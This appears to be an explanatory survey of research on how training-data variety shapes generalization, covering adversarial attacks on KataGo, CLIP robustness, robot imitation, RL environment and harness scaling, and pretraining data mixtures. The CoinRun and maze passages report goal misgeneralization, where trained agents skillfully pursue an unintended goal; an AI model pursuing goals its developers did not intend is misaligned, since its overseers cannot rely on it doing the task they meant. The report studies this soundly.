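*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers and did better on cyclic positions than a similar convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable. An Alignment Forum reader of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defense tests, dropped an earlier guess that convolutions were to blame. The reader suggested instead that the attacks keep the capture too many moves away for the network to detect. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that when the attacker beat a KataGo with more search, the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture on average, compared with six when KataGo searched less. But distance alone would not explain why breaking the ring changes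 the evaluation so much.

### The right skills and the wrong goal

KataGo played to win but misjudged the board. A program can also play skillfully towards the wrong goal, as happened in CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this simple video game, in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin, which is always at the far right.

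In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in the training favored reaching the coin. To see where the agents were heading, the researchers let them pass through the wall at the end. The agents kept going right all 114 times they reached it. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents keep their skills in the new levels but pursue an unintended goal.

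The success rate can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13 percent of the time, but a baseline agent got it 55.5 percent of the time because the coin is often on the way. The small difference may just mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

The program that generated the training levels already varied their layout, obstacles and difficulty, but it always put the coin at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find coins throughout it.

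These results agree with the sheep-and-goats calculation, in which a few counterexamples are enough to make a previously perfect shortcut the worse rule. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues was less encouraging. They trained an agent, a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse still went there when they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese at random points in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Results improved, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location was already an unreliable cue. So the amount of variation needed can differ a lot between two simple games.

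In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned to seek the color rather than the shape. The training data fit either goal. A developer who wanted the agent to seek lines would have needed training examples that separated color from shape, or a learning method that favors shape.

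### Is narrow data to blame?

CoinRun gives the clearer evidence, because the researchers changed where the coin appeared and the agents' behavior changed with it. No attacker was involved. But the training lacked a very specific kind of variety, and adding chess or an encyclopedia to it would still have given the agents no reason to prefer the coin to the wall.

One explanation for KataGo's failures is that self-play made its training data too narrow. Both players are the same program, so positions it has no reason to create seldom come up. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only an equally strong copy that reasons the same way may discourage exploration and leave the program with a way of judging groups that fails on rings. The early passing trick supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's prediction of the final score was wildly wrong just before it lost,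 while the attacker's much smaller network, which had played many such games, predicted the score accurately. A convolutional network can therefore judge those positions if it has seen enough of them.

Architecture now looks like a weaker explanation, since the vision transformer failed too. But it also learned by self-play, and testing one transformer doesn't rule out that a deeper one or another design would do better. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether the problem comes from self-play or from deep learning more generally. Their results give some reason to suspect deep learning, because KataGo received many examples of rings and still did not learn the idea, which a beginner picks up quickly.

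KataGo's 97 percent loss rate against the cyclic attacker is weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary games, because the attacker was trained specifically to beat it. Wang and colleagues used the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor for that training. They know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although many amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. Broad training doesn't prevent this kind of failure. Tseng and colleagues cite studies in which image classifiers and large language models, whose training data is far more varied than a Go program's, fail badly on inputs designed to break them. The Go results therefore can't show that a broader system would have resisted the attack.

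A better test would train two Go programs with the same network and the same number of games, one by self-play and the other against many different opponents, and then attack both equally hard. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying training against a population of strategies, but none of their three defenses did. The nine-round arms race came closest, but all its attackers descended from the original cyclic attacker, so KataGo still trained against a narrow range of opponents.

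## What made some image models robust to unfamiliar pictures?

Experiments with images come closer than the Go experiments to isolating the effect of variety, because researchers can train the same network on different collections of pictures. Researchers ran many of these experiments to explain why CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021, recognized objects in sketches, artworks and oddly angled photographs far better than earlier models that were equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

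Those earlier models usually learned from ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "banana" and "rocking chair". In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead used 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms and took at most 20,000 pairs per term so that popular subjects would not dominate.

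CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Each training step takes 32,768 images with their captions and adjusts both networks so that each image's numbers become more similar to its own caption's and less similar to those of the other 32,767 captions. Nobody has to sort the images into classes, and a caption can mention an activity, a place or a style that no list of classes includes.

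After training, CLIP can sort images into classes without any labeled examples of those classes, which is called zero-shot classification. Someone writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the class whose text best matches the image. The best version classified 76.2 percent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly this way, about the same as ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet.

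### Separating robustness from accuracy

Researchers had already built several sets of unusual test images for the ImageNet classes. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected in nearly the same way as the originals. ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints. ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions, and ImageNet Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with EfficientNet-L2, one of the best ImageNet models of the time, which had also learned from 300 million other images.

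| Test images | CLIP, zero-shot | EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 80.2% |
| ObjectNet | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.2% | 47.6% |

ObjectNet and ImageNet-R cover only some of the 1,000 classes, so a model's scores on them can't be compared directly with its ImageNet score. The two models can still be compared within each row, and CLIP was ahead on three of the four unusual sets despite being 12 points behind on ordinary photographs.

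Models that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on unusual ones too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that its ordinary score predicts. To get the prediction, they plotted the two accuracies of 78 standard ImageNet models against each other and fitted a line. If acc₁ is a model's accuracy on ordinary data, acc₂ its accuracy on shifted data and β the fitted line, effective robustness is

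acc₂ − β(acc₁).

They fitted the line after converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, the step from 90 to 95 percent is almost four times as large as the one from 50 to 55 percent.

The ImageNetV2 row shows how this works. ImageNet models typically lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so a model that scores 76.2 percent on ImageNet should score about 64.2 percent there. CLIP scored 70.1 percent, so its effective robustness was about 6 points. EfficientNet-L2 lost only 8 points, but the line predicts smaller losses for more accurate models, and Taori and colleagues put its effective robustness at just 1.1 points. It still scored ten points higher than CLIP on ImageNetV2. A program that guesses at random loses no accuracy when the images change, so high effective robustness can go with low accuracy.

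CLIP's results were surprising because so little had worked before. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 86 with techniques meant to increase robustness, and most of those techniques did not help with natural changes in the images. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several tests. The gains were usually one or two points, though they reached 29.1 points on ImageNet-R. CLIP closed up to 75 percent of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted tests. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) places the zero-shot models well above the line on the average of five such tests.

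Radford and colleagues suggested that a zero-shot model can't rely on a shortcut that exists only in ImageNet, because it has never trained on ImageNet. Most of CLIP's advantage disappeared when they fitted a classifier to its features using ImageNet's labels. But they pointed out that CLIP's large, varied dataset or its captions could also explain the result.

### Which difference mattered?

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of the models' robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the captions, the texts used for classification, and the contrastive loss, which trains a model to represent matching images and captions similarly and mismatched ones differently.

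To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed the same images with and without them. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one model on these images and captions, using CLIP's method, and trained the same image network as an ordinary classifier on the class labels. The caption model scored 31.5 percent on ImageNet and 24.0 percent on ImageNetV2. A classifier trained on 30 percent of the images scored similarly, at 29.3 and 23.1 percent. On most of the tests, both kinds of model fell near the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption model with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

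A second experiment kept the varied images, nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures from a set called YFCC-15M, but used much less language. The researchers started with a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 percent for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet, so varied images gave nearly the same benefit with very little use of captions.

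Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred variations of the texts used for classification. Some increased effective robustness, but only by as much as expected from the accuracy they lost. Other models trained with a contrastive loss on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness. This left the kinds of images in the training data as the main cause.

The evidence on dataset size is less direct, because Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments. Taori and colleagues had trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet and found that size affected accuracy but not effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Reducing the number of classes from 1,000 to 125 did not change effective robustness either, so including more kinds of object did not help when the photographs came from the same collection. None of these training sets was larger than ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues noted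 that size might matter beyond that point. But they also tested a model trained on 300 million Google images, and its effective robustness was −0.23 points, so a huge dataset is not enough to make a model robust.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP was robust because its training images were more diverse, but they didn't vary diversity by itself. YFCC-15M and much of ImageNet even come from the same website. The experiments show that the choice of images matters, but not which property of the images is responsible.

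### Common and rare objects

Large web collections are also uneven, with a few objects appearing in a great many images and most appearing in few. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, studied how well models handle this imbalance. Robustness here means that a model's accuracy on a class depends little on how common that class was in training, which is different from effective robustness.

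CLIP was less biased towards common classes than ordinary classifiers, partly because of its training task. A batch of 1,024 captioned ImageNet images contains only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so the model doesn't have to distinguish a rare class from every common class at every step. When Wen and colleagues made a classifier choose among a random subset of classes at each step, it also became less biased. More descriptive captions reduced the bias further. The training task and the captions therefore helped with rare classes, though they had contributed little to effective robustness in Fang and colleagues' tests.

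Wen and colleagues then varied the images while keeping their number fixed. Extreme imbalance between classes made the models more biased, while more varied images within each class made them less biased. The variety in a web collection can therefore help a model even as its class imbalance harms it.

### Mixing styles on purpose

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied the diversity of training data directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They used the DomainNet dataset, which shows the same 345 kinds of object as photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They tested models on 15 of these kinds, including axes, lions and pizzas, in one style at a time. A model tested on sketches had to identify sketches of the 15 kinds, choosing from all 345 names.

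All the models learned from the captioned ImageNet photographs and DomainNet's own photographs. Kempf and colleagues then added other material in different combinations:

- nothing else
- every other style except the test style
- the test style only, but without the 15 test objects
- every other style, plus the test style without the 15 test objects

Every mixture showed the test objects in photographs and in any other styles it included. For each test style, the researchers kept the datasets at similar sizes, so the more varied ones were not much larger. They also trained models on the last mixture with the missing images put back, to see how well a model could do with direct examples. The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs.

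| Added to the photographs | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Other styles | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Part of the test style | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| Other styles and part of the test style | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| Other styles and all of the test style | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

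When the models were tested on sketches, adding the other styles to the training data raised accuracy from 19.5 to 30.1 percent, although the models had seen no DomainNet sketches. Accuracy rose by about seven points on clipart and by a small amount on infographics. It did not improve on paintings, perhaps because they already resemble photographs in their level of detail.

The choice of added styles also mattered. The researchers started with photographs and some sketches, then added the other styles one by one. Clipart and paintings helped most with the missing sketches, while infographics and doodles did little or slightly reduced accuracy. When clipart was the test style, sketches helped most, and infographics and doodles again slightly reduced accuracy. Adding a source can therefore dilute useful data. Kempf and colleagues also cite *Quality Not Quantity*, a 2022 study of CLIP by Nguyen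 and colleagues, for the finding that a dataset's quality matters more than its size.

The results also held for other image networks and a different contrastive loss, but they were weaker with larger collections of photographs. When the other styles were added to a collection of three million captioned images, accuracy on sketches rose from 31.5 to 35.1 percent, but accuracy on clipart stayed about the same. The researchers think the added styles helped less because the larger collections already contained some drawings.

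### When seeing part of a style makes things worse

Surprisingly, training on pictures of some objects in the test style usually made no difference to accuracy on other objects in that style, or lowered it slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models were learning a shortcut. A model trained on sketches of 330 objects, for example, could learn that every sketch shows one of those 330, and then fail on sketches of the 15 others it was tested on. When they replaced the training sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers, accuracy on the test sketches rose from 28.1 to 36.9 percent in the varied mixture and from 19.2 to 27.1 percent in the mixture without other styles.

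So sketches of other objects do teach a model something about sketches in general. But the replacement may have hidden the shortcut instead of removing it, because a model can't give a wrong answer that isn't on the list. In practice, developers often don't know which answers users will ask a model to choose from.

Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures also benefited from more styles, so the gain from adding styles doesn't depend on captions. Kempf and colleagues report that CLIP was consistently more robust than the classifiers, judging by accuracy on shifted images relative to accuracy on ordinary ones. But neither was consistently more accurate on the shifted images themselves. When the test style was left out of training entirely, the classifiers were ahead in four of the five styles, for example by 30.8 to 27.4 percent on clipart, and CLIP was ahead only on sketches. When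 the varied mixture included part of the test style, CLIP led on clipart, paintings and sketches. Captions may therefore still help in some mixtures, and *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) had already defended them as a source of robustness.

Doodles were the clearest failure. A CLIP model trained on the varied mixture identified 50.7 percent of doodles when its training had included doodles of the same objects, but only 1.7 percent when it had not. It had learned to recognize particular doodles without connecting them to other pictures of the same objects. Kempf and colleagues first suspected that captions naming the style, such as "a doodle of a lion", were the cause. Without those captions, the final numbers CLIP computed for doodles were closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on the unseen objects was only 0.7 percent. The parts of the network that mattered most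 for doodles overlapped less with those for other styles. The researchers conclude that a model must share its internal processing between styles to generalize. That fits their measurements, but they did not test whether forcing the network to share more would fix the problem.

### Coverage or extrapolation?

A broad dataset might make a model robust simply because it already contains images like the ones in the test. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP read digitally printed words well but identified only 88 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic test set. A simple statistical model that used the raw pixels got 92.5 percent. The simple model had the advantage of training on such digits, but the digits are very easy to tell apart. The researchers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no similar images. They described CLIP as an attempt to get around fragile generalization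 by covering everything in the training data, and called the assumption that this would work "naive".

Radford and colleagues also trained one model on YFCC-15M and another on an equally large sample of their own data. The two models had almost the same average accuracy across a wide range of tests, 29.6 and 30.0 percent. But the YFCC model recognized 48.6 percent of flowers, compared with 21.7 percent for the other, and did worse on cars. They suspect that these differences reflect how many pictures of flowers and cars each dataset contains.

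Close matches between training and test images don't fully explain CLIP's robustness. In a 2024 study that Kempf and colleagues discuss, Mayilvahanan and colleagues took a set of 200 million training images and removed those that closely resembled the test images. CLIP's performance fell only slightly, which Wen and colleagues read as evidence that CLIP learns general features. In a second study that year, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed everything except natural photographs, and CLIP's performance fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet. CLIP apparently needs drawings or other artwork of some kind in its training data, but it can do without near copies of the test sketches.

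Kempf and colleagues' mixtures show that a model that knows lions from photographs and has seen other things drawn can often recognize a drawn lion, although less reliably than a model that has seen drawn lions. Restoring the missing images closed the gap gradually, and the models reached their best accuracy only when all the images were back. These experiments used between about half a million and ten million images, so the gap might be smaller at CLIP's scale. The strongest sign of extrapolation is that a mixture with no DomainNet sketches raised accuracy on sketches by ten points, but that mixture included clipart and paintings, which have much in common with sketches. The same kind of mixture raised accuracy on doodles, which had less in common with the other styles, only from 0.8 to 4.8 percent.

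## Do more examples help, or more kinds of situation?

Situations that a program generates, as in many video games, are easier to count than the styles or settings in a collection of images. Researchers can therefore vary the number of situations and the amount of practice separately. Cobbe and colleagues, who created the CoinRun game, did this in 2019 and 2020 by training agents on different numbers of generated levels. They found that agents could do well on a large set of training levels and still do worse on new ones, and that adding training levels reduced the difference.

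In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) point out that developers use "environment scaling" to mean three different things. They may collect more attempts at the same tasks, add new tasks under the same rules (as a new game level changes the layout but not the controls or physics), or add environments with different rules. Different rules change which actions are available to the agent, what those actions do, or what information or feedback it gets. The agent must be able to detect the change by acting, so rewriting an environment's code doesn't count if everything still behaves the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need many sets of rules to learn to cope with new ones. This fits Richens and colleagues' proof that coping with new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

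### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Robot experiments show the difference between examples and situations most clearly. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes a robot arm trained to imitate more than 40,000 demonstrations, which researchers recorded with a hand-held gripper. In one task, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and puts it down on a red coaster. In another, it places a computer mouse facing forward on a mouse pad. Testers gave each step up to three points without knowing which version of the robot's program they were scoring, and the researchers rescaled the totals to make a perfect score 1.

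The main experiment used 32 rooms, each with its own object, and about 110 usable demonstrations per room. The researchers trained separate programs on between 1 and 32 of these room-object pairs, using all or only a fraction of the demonstrations, and tested them in eight new rooms with new objects. The published scores include four programs for each task that learned from about 450 demonstrations in total:

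| Room-object pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Bottle score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Spreading the same number of demonstrations over more rooms and objects more than doubled the mouse score. Adding demonstrations in the same rooms did much less. With 8 room-object pairs, going from about 220 to 890 demonstrations changed the mouse score from 0.62 to 0.56 and the bottle score from 0.69 to 0.63. The scores stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Below that point, extra demonstrations did help. With 32 pairs but only three or four demonstrations of each, the bottle score was 0.44.

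The researchers also varied rooms and objects separately. Training with eight objects in one room was enough to score about 0.8 on new objects in both tasks. Training with one object in eight rooms scored only 0.69 for the bottle and 0.60 for the mouse in new rooms. Once the training covered 16 rooms, adding more objects to each room made almost no difference. The researchers therefore recommend using as many rooms as possible, with one object in each.

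### What the power law predicts

The researchers found that the gap between a program's score and a perfect score roughly follows a power law. If n is the number of room-object pairs,

gap = βnᵅ,

where β and α are constants fitted to the results and α is negative. Each doubling of n then reduces the gap by the same proportion. For the mouse task, the six scores from programs trained on all the demonstrations give β = 1.263 and α = −0.683, so each doubling leaves 62 percent of the gap. A gap of 0.20 would shrink to about 0.12 after one doubling and 0.08 after two. Reducing it to a tenth of its size would take 29 times as many pairs.

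From this law, the researchers predict, but have not tested, that a mouse score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. The prediction is very uncertain. For one pair, the law gives a gap of 1.26, although the largest possible gap is 1. The measured gap shrank by only 2 percent when the number of pairs went from one to two, but by 62 percent from 16 to 32. If it kept shrinking by 62 percent with each doubling, about 140 pairs would be enough. But some errors might remain however many rooms the training covers, and the researchers had too few measurements to estimate how many.

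Their practical advice was better supported. They tested it on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, using 50 demonstrations for each of 32 pairs. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In new rooms with new objects, the robot succeeded in 87.5 percent of towel trials and 90 percent of charger trials.

This success also depended on broad data from an earlier stage. The program's vision component started as DINOv2, a general vision model pretrained on a large image collection. When the researchers trained that component from scratch on the same bottle demonstrations, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. The score was also close to zero when they used DINOv2 without training it further on the robot's task. So 32 rooms were enough for a program whose vision component was already pretrained on many images, and each program still did only one task.

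### From one environment to 256

For language models, the closest equivalent is an experiment in *RLVE* by Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), who built 400 environments for reinforcement learning, including multiplication, Sudoku and many adapted programming contest problems. Each environment has a question template, a program that generates problems and a program that checks answers. In the sorting environment, for example, the generator produces a list of numbers, and the model has to put them in order without running code. A single environment can generate endless problems, so a model trained on only one never runs out of examples.

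Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and drew 50 problems from each. They formed four training collections from the rest, with 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing all the smaller ones. The first collection had only multiplication. The second added division, sorting and a number game, and the third added tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network. They used the same training setup for every collection and repeated the experiment with four models, one with 7 billion weights and three with 1.5 billion.

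All four models did better on the test environments when trained on more environments. One of them, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had already been trained with reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. That earlier training took more than 20,000 GPU hours and used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, logic, science and following instructions.

Zeng and colleagues then trained ProRL-1.5B-v2 on all 400 environments and tested it on six public benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. Its average score rose by 3.37 percentage points after about 1,100 processor hours, compared with 0.49 points after 3,600 hours of further training on its original problems. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model, unlike the original problems. It does show that the benefit of training on the new environments extends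 beyond the researchers' own test environments.

Judging by the published lists, several of the test environments closely resemble ones in the collection of 256. One test task is to find a network's minimum spanning tree, the lowest-weight set of links that connects every point, and one training task is to count such trees. The test set also includes "SkyscraperPuzzle" and "CountdownClose", while the training set includes "SkyscraperSumPuzzle" and "CountdownEqual". None of these three training environments is in the collection of 16, so part of the gain from 16 to 256 may come from practice on problems similar to those in the test. Zeng and colleagues also used only one collection of each size, so their results don't separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of which ones were chosen.

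In Zhang and colleagues' terms, these environments are probably closer to 400 kinds of task than to 400 sets of rules. The model always reads one question and writes one answer, and only the question and the checking program change. Every question is complete and has an answer a program can check, so the results are not evidence about judgment.

### Four kinds of programming problem

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, first tried adding more examples. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on either 25,000 or 81,000 real programming contest problems. Its scores leveled off early in both cases.

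They then compared two sets of 20,000 problems that another language model had written. One set came from a single environment, where the model writes a function that turns given inputs into given outputs. The other had 5,000 problems from that environment and 5,000 from each of three others. In one of these, the model gets a function and an input and predicts the output, such as 9 when the function squares a number and the input is 3. In another, it gets the function and the output 9 and has to find an input that works, such as 3 or −3. In the third, it looks for an input that makes a program fail a test.

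The model trained on the mixed set did clearly better on two mathematics benchmarks, although none of the environments taught mathematics as such. On new programming problems, the model trained on the single environment was slightly ahead when each model had one attempt per problem, but the mixed-set model was ahead when each had ten attempts and needed only one success. Training on the single environment also made the model better at easy programming problems and worse at medium ones, a pattern that did not appear with the mixed set.

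The mixed set also compared well with the 25,000 real contest problems. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern in this comparison, and Llama 3.1 8B did better with the mixed set on mathematics and on programming with ten attempts. But the real and generated problems differ in difficulty and other ways, not only in variety. The comparison between one and four generated environments is better evidence because it keeps the number of problems and the way of producing them the same.

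### Changing the software around an agent

An agent built on a language model also depends on its harness, the software that lists the model's tools, returns their results and controls how much of the earlier work the model can see. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the tasks the same and varied the harness. They made three versions of each of five parts: the opening instructions, the tools, the format of the results, the handling of earlier messages and the working procedure. In one version of the tools, for example, the tools have meaningless names and appear among decoys that do nothing.

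Five parts with three versions each give 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. To choose a small but balanced set, Bai and colleagues required every pair of versions from two different parts to occur equally often. Any two parts have nine such pairs, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine. Nine is too few, because a balanced design here needs at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11. They therefore used 18, in which every pair occurs twice.

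They trained models by reinforcement learning with either one harness or all 18, and tested them on 18 other combinations. They also used Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness for coding agents, which was not built from these parts. These are the scores of the larger model, with 30 billion weights, on a benchmark of general computer tasks:

| Harness used in the test | Trained with one harness | Trained with 18 harnesses |
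|---|---|---|
| The single training harness | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| 18 unseen combinations | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 49.6 |

The model trained with one harness lost almost 12 points when the harness changed. The model trained with 18 lost only one point on new combinations of harness parts, and it did nearly as well as the first model in the original harness. The gain with Claude Code was smaller, which makes sense because the new combinations reused parts from training. Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models and two reinforcement learning algorithms. Averaged over three benchmarks, training with 18 harnesses raised the score on unseen combinations by 3.6 to 9.8 points.

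Training with one harness could be worse than no further training. On a benchmark of professional work in Claude Code, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 6.8 before reinforcement learning, 5.8 after training with one harness, and 14.8 after training with 18 harnesses.

But more harnesses did not always help. On the benchmark of general computer tasks, the 4-billion-weight model scored 37.3 on unseen combinations after training with one harness and 48.8 after training with three that together included every version of every part. It scored 47.9 after training with 18 harnesses chosen at random and 52.8 with the balanced 18. On a second benchmark, the random 18 beat the three, but the balanced 18 were again best.

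Training with all 243 harnesses gave worse results than training with the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the ones used in the test. This may be because the same amount of training was spread over more harnesses. The models trained for 300 steps of 16 tasks, which makes 4,800 pairings of a task with a harness. That is about 267 per harness with 18 harnesses, but only 20 with 243. Behnia and colleagues' most diverse data also needed longer training to catch up.

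### Choosing situations to match a model's weaknesses

A developer with limited training time could also choose situations based on where the model fails. RLVE does a simple version of this by adjusting difficulty. Each environment starts with its easiest problems and adds a harder level when the model gets at least 90 percent of the current hardest level right. Zeng and colleagues compared this with drawing problems at random from levels 0 to 20 in the same 256 environments. All four models did worse with random drawing, even though the range included every level they had reached with the adjustment. Many of the problems were too easy or too hard to teach them anything.

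*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts situations to an agent's particular mistakes. The system runs an agent on a task, identifies a weakness and changes the environment to give practice on it. For example, an agent in a simulated household has to put a clean mug on a desk. If the agent can only find mugs in plain view, the system can hide the mug in a drawer. It can also shorten the room description, or add a second task so that the agent has to keep going. It then runs the agent again and keeps the change only if the new version is useful practice and still solvable. The original program still checks for success, so nobody has to write a new one.

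On a benchmark of real software faults, Huang and colleagues gave the agent equal numbers of adapted, human-built and automatically generated environments. The agent kept improving as they added adapted environments, but the gains from the other two kinds leveled off. Across five benchmarks, practicing in adapted environments rather than the originals raised scores on new tasks by up to 9.0 points. In most of these tests, the researchers extracted reusable skills from the agent's practice. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the largest gain was 6.5 points.

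Targeting takes more compute for the same number of environments, because the system has to run the agent before and after each change. The practice and test tasks were different but came from the same benchmarks. Targeting can make better use of a limited number of environments, but it can only correct weaknesses that show up in the practice tasks. An agent that always finds the mug may still have trouble in a kind of place that the benchmark doesn't include, and the system would have no failure there to learn from.

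## What do experiments with data mixtures show?

Choosing text for pretraining involves the same trade-off as choosing practice situations for an agent. The training budget is limited, so every token of program code replaces a token of something else. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, survey ways to set a data mixture, the share of training tokens from each domain.

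The simplest rule is to use each domain in proportion to its size. Many multilingual models are trained on flatter shares, computed by raising each share to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to total 100 percent. Published values of T range from 1.43 to 3.33. With T = 2, shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent become 76.7 percent for the large domain and 7.8 percent for each small one, and the effective number of domains rises from 1.2 to 2.2. These rules take almost no computation, but they don't account for what a model learns from each domain. Measuring that directly would require a full training run for every candidate mixture, which would take too much computation.

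### Predicting a good mixture from small models

Most recent methods use small models to predict what a large one would do:

1. Divide the corpus into domains, such as web topics, program code and scientific papers.
2. Train many small "proxy" models, each on a different mixture, and test them.
3. Fit a function that predicts the loss or test score from the shares.
4. Find the shares with the best predicted result.
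5. Train the large model on those shares.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the true next token a probability of about 14 percent, and a loss of 3 means about 5 percent. A common choice for the function is the exponential mixing law, which Ye and colleagues proposed in *Data Mixing Laws*. *Aioli* (2024) gives it in this form, where pⱼ is the share of domain j:

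Lᵢ = cᵢ + bᵢ exp(−Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ).

Here cᵢ is a lower bound on the loss on domain i, bᵢ sets how much of the loss depends on the mixture, and Aᵢⱼ measures how much domain j's text helps with domain i. Across six data settings, the law accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in loss.

Suppose a corpus has only recipes and court rulings, and training on one does not help with the other. If r is the share of recipes, let the loss be 2 + exp(−3r) on recipes and 2 + exp(−3(1 − r)) on court rulings.

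| Share of recipes | Loss on recipes | Loss on court rulings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.05 | 3.00 | 2.52 |
| 90% | 2.07 | 2.74 | 2.40 |
| 70% | 2.12 | 2.41 | 2.26 |
| 50% | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

Equal shares of each domain give the lowest average. Raising the share of court rulings from 0 to 10 percent lowers the average by 0.12, but going from 40 to 50 percent lowers it by only 0.01, so most of the benefit comes from including some of each domain.

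The best mixture also depends on how much weight the developer gives each domain. If recipes count three times as much as court rulings, the best share of recipes is 68 percent. If recipes get more than about 95 percent of the weight, the best mixture has no court rulings at all. The method therefore produces a broad mixture only when the developer sets a broad goal or when training on one domain improves performance on another.

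*RegMix* (2024) replaced the formula with a more flexible kind of regression. Its main experiment, as described in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026), used 17 domains from the Pile, a public text collection, and 512 proxy models with a million weights each. The researchers fitted a set of decision trees to the results, used the trees to predict the loss for many random mixtures, and chose from those with the lowest predicted loss. Decision trees can capture irregular patterns, but they need more proxy runs to do so.

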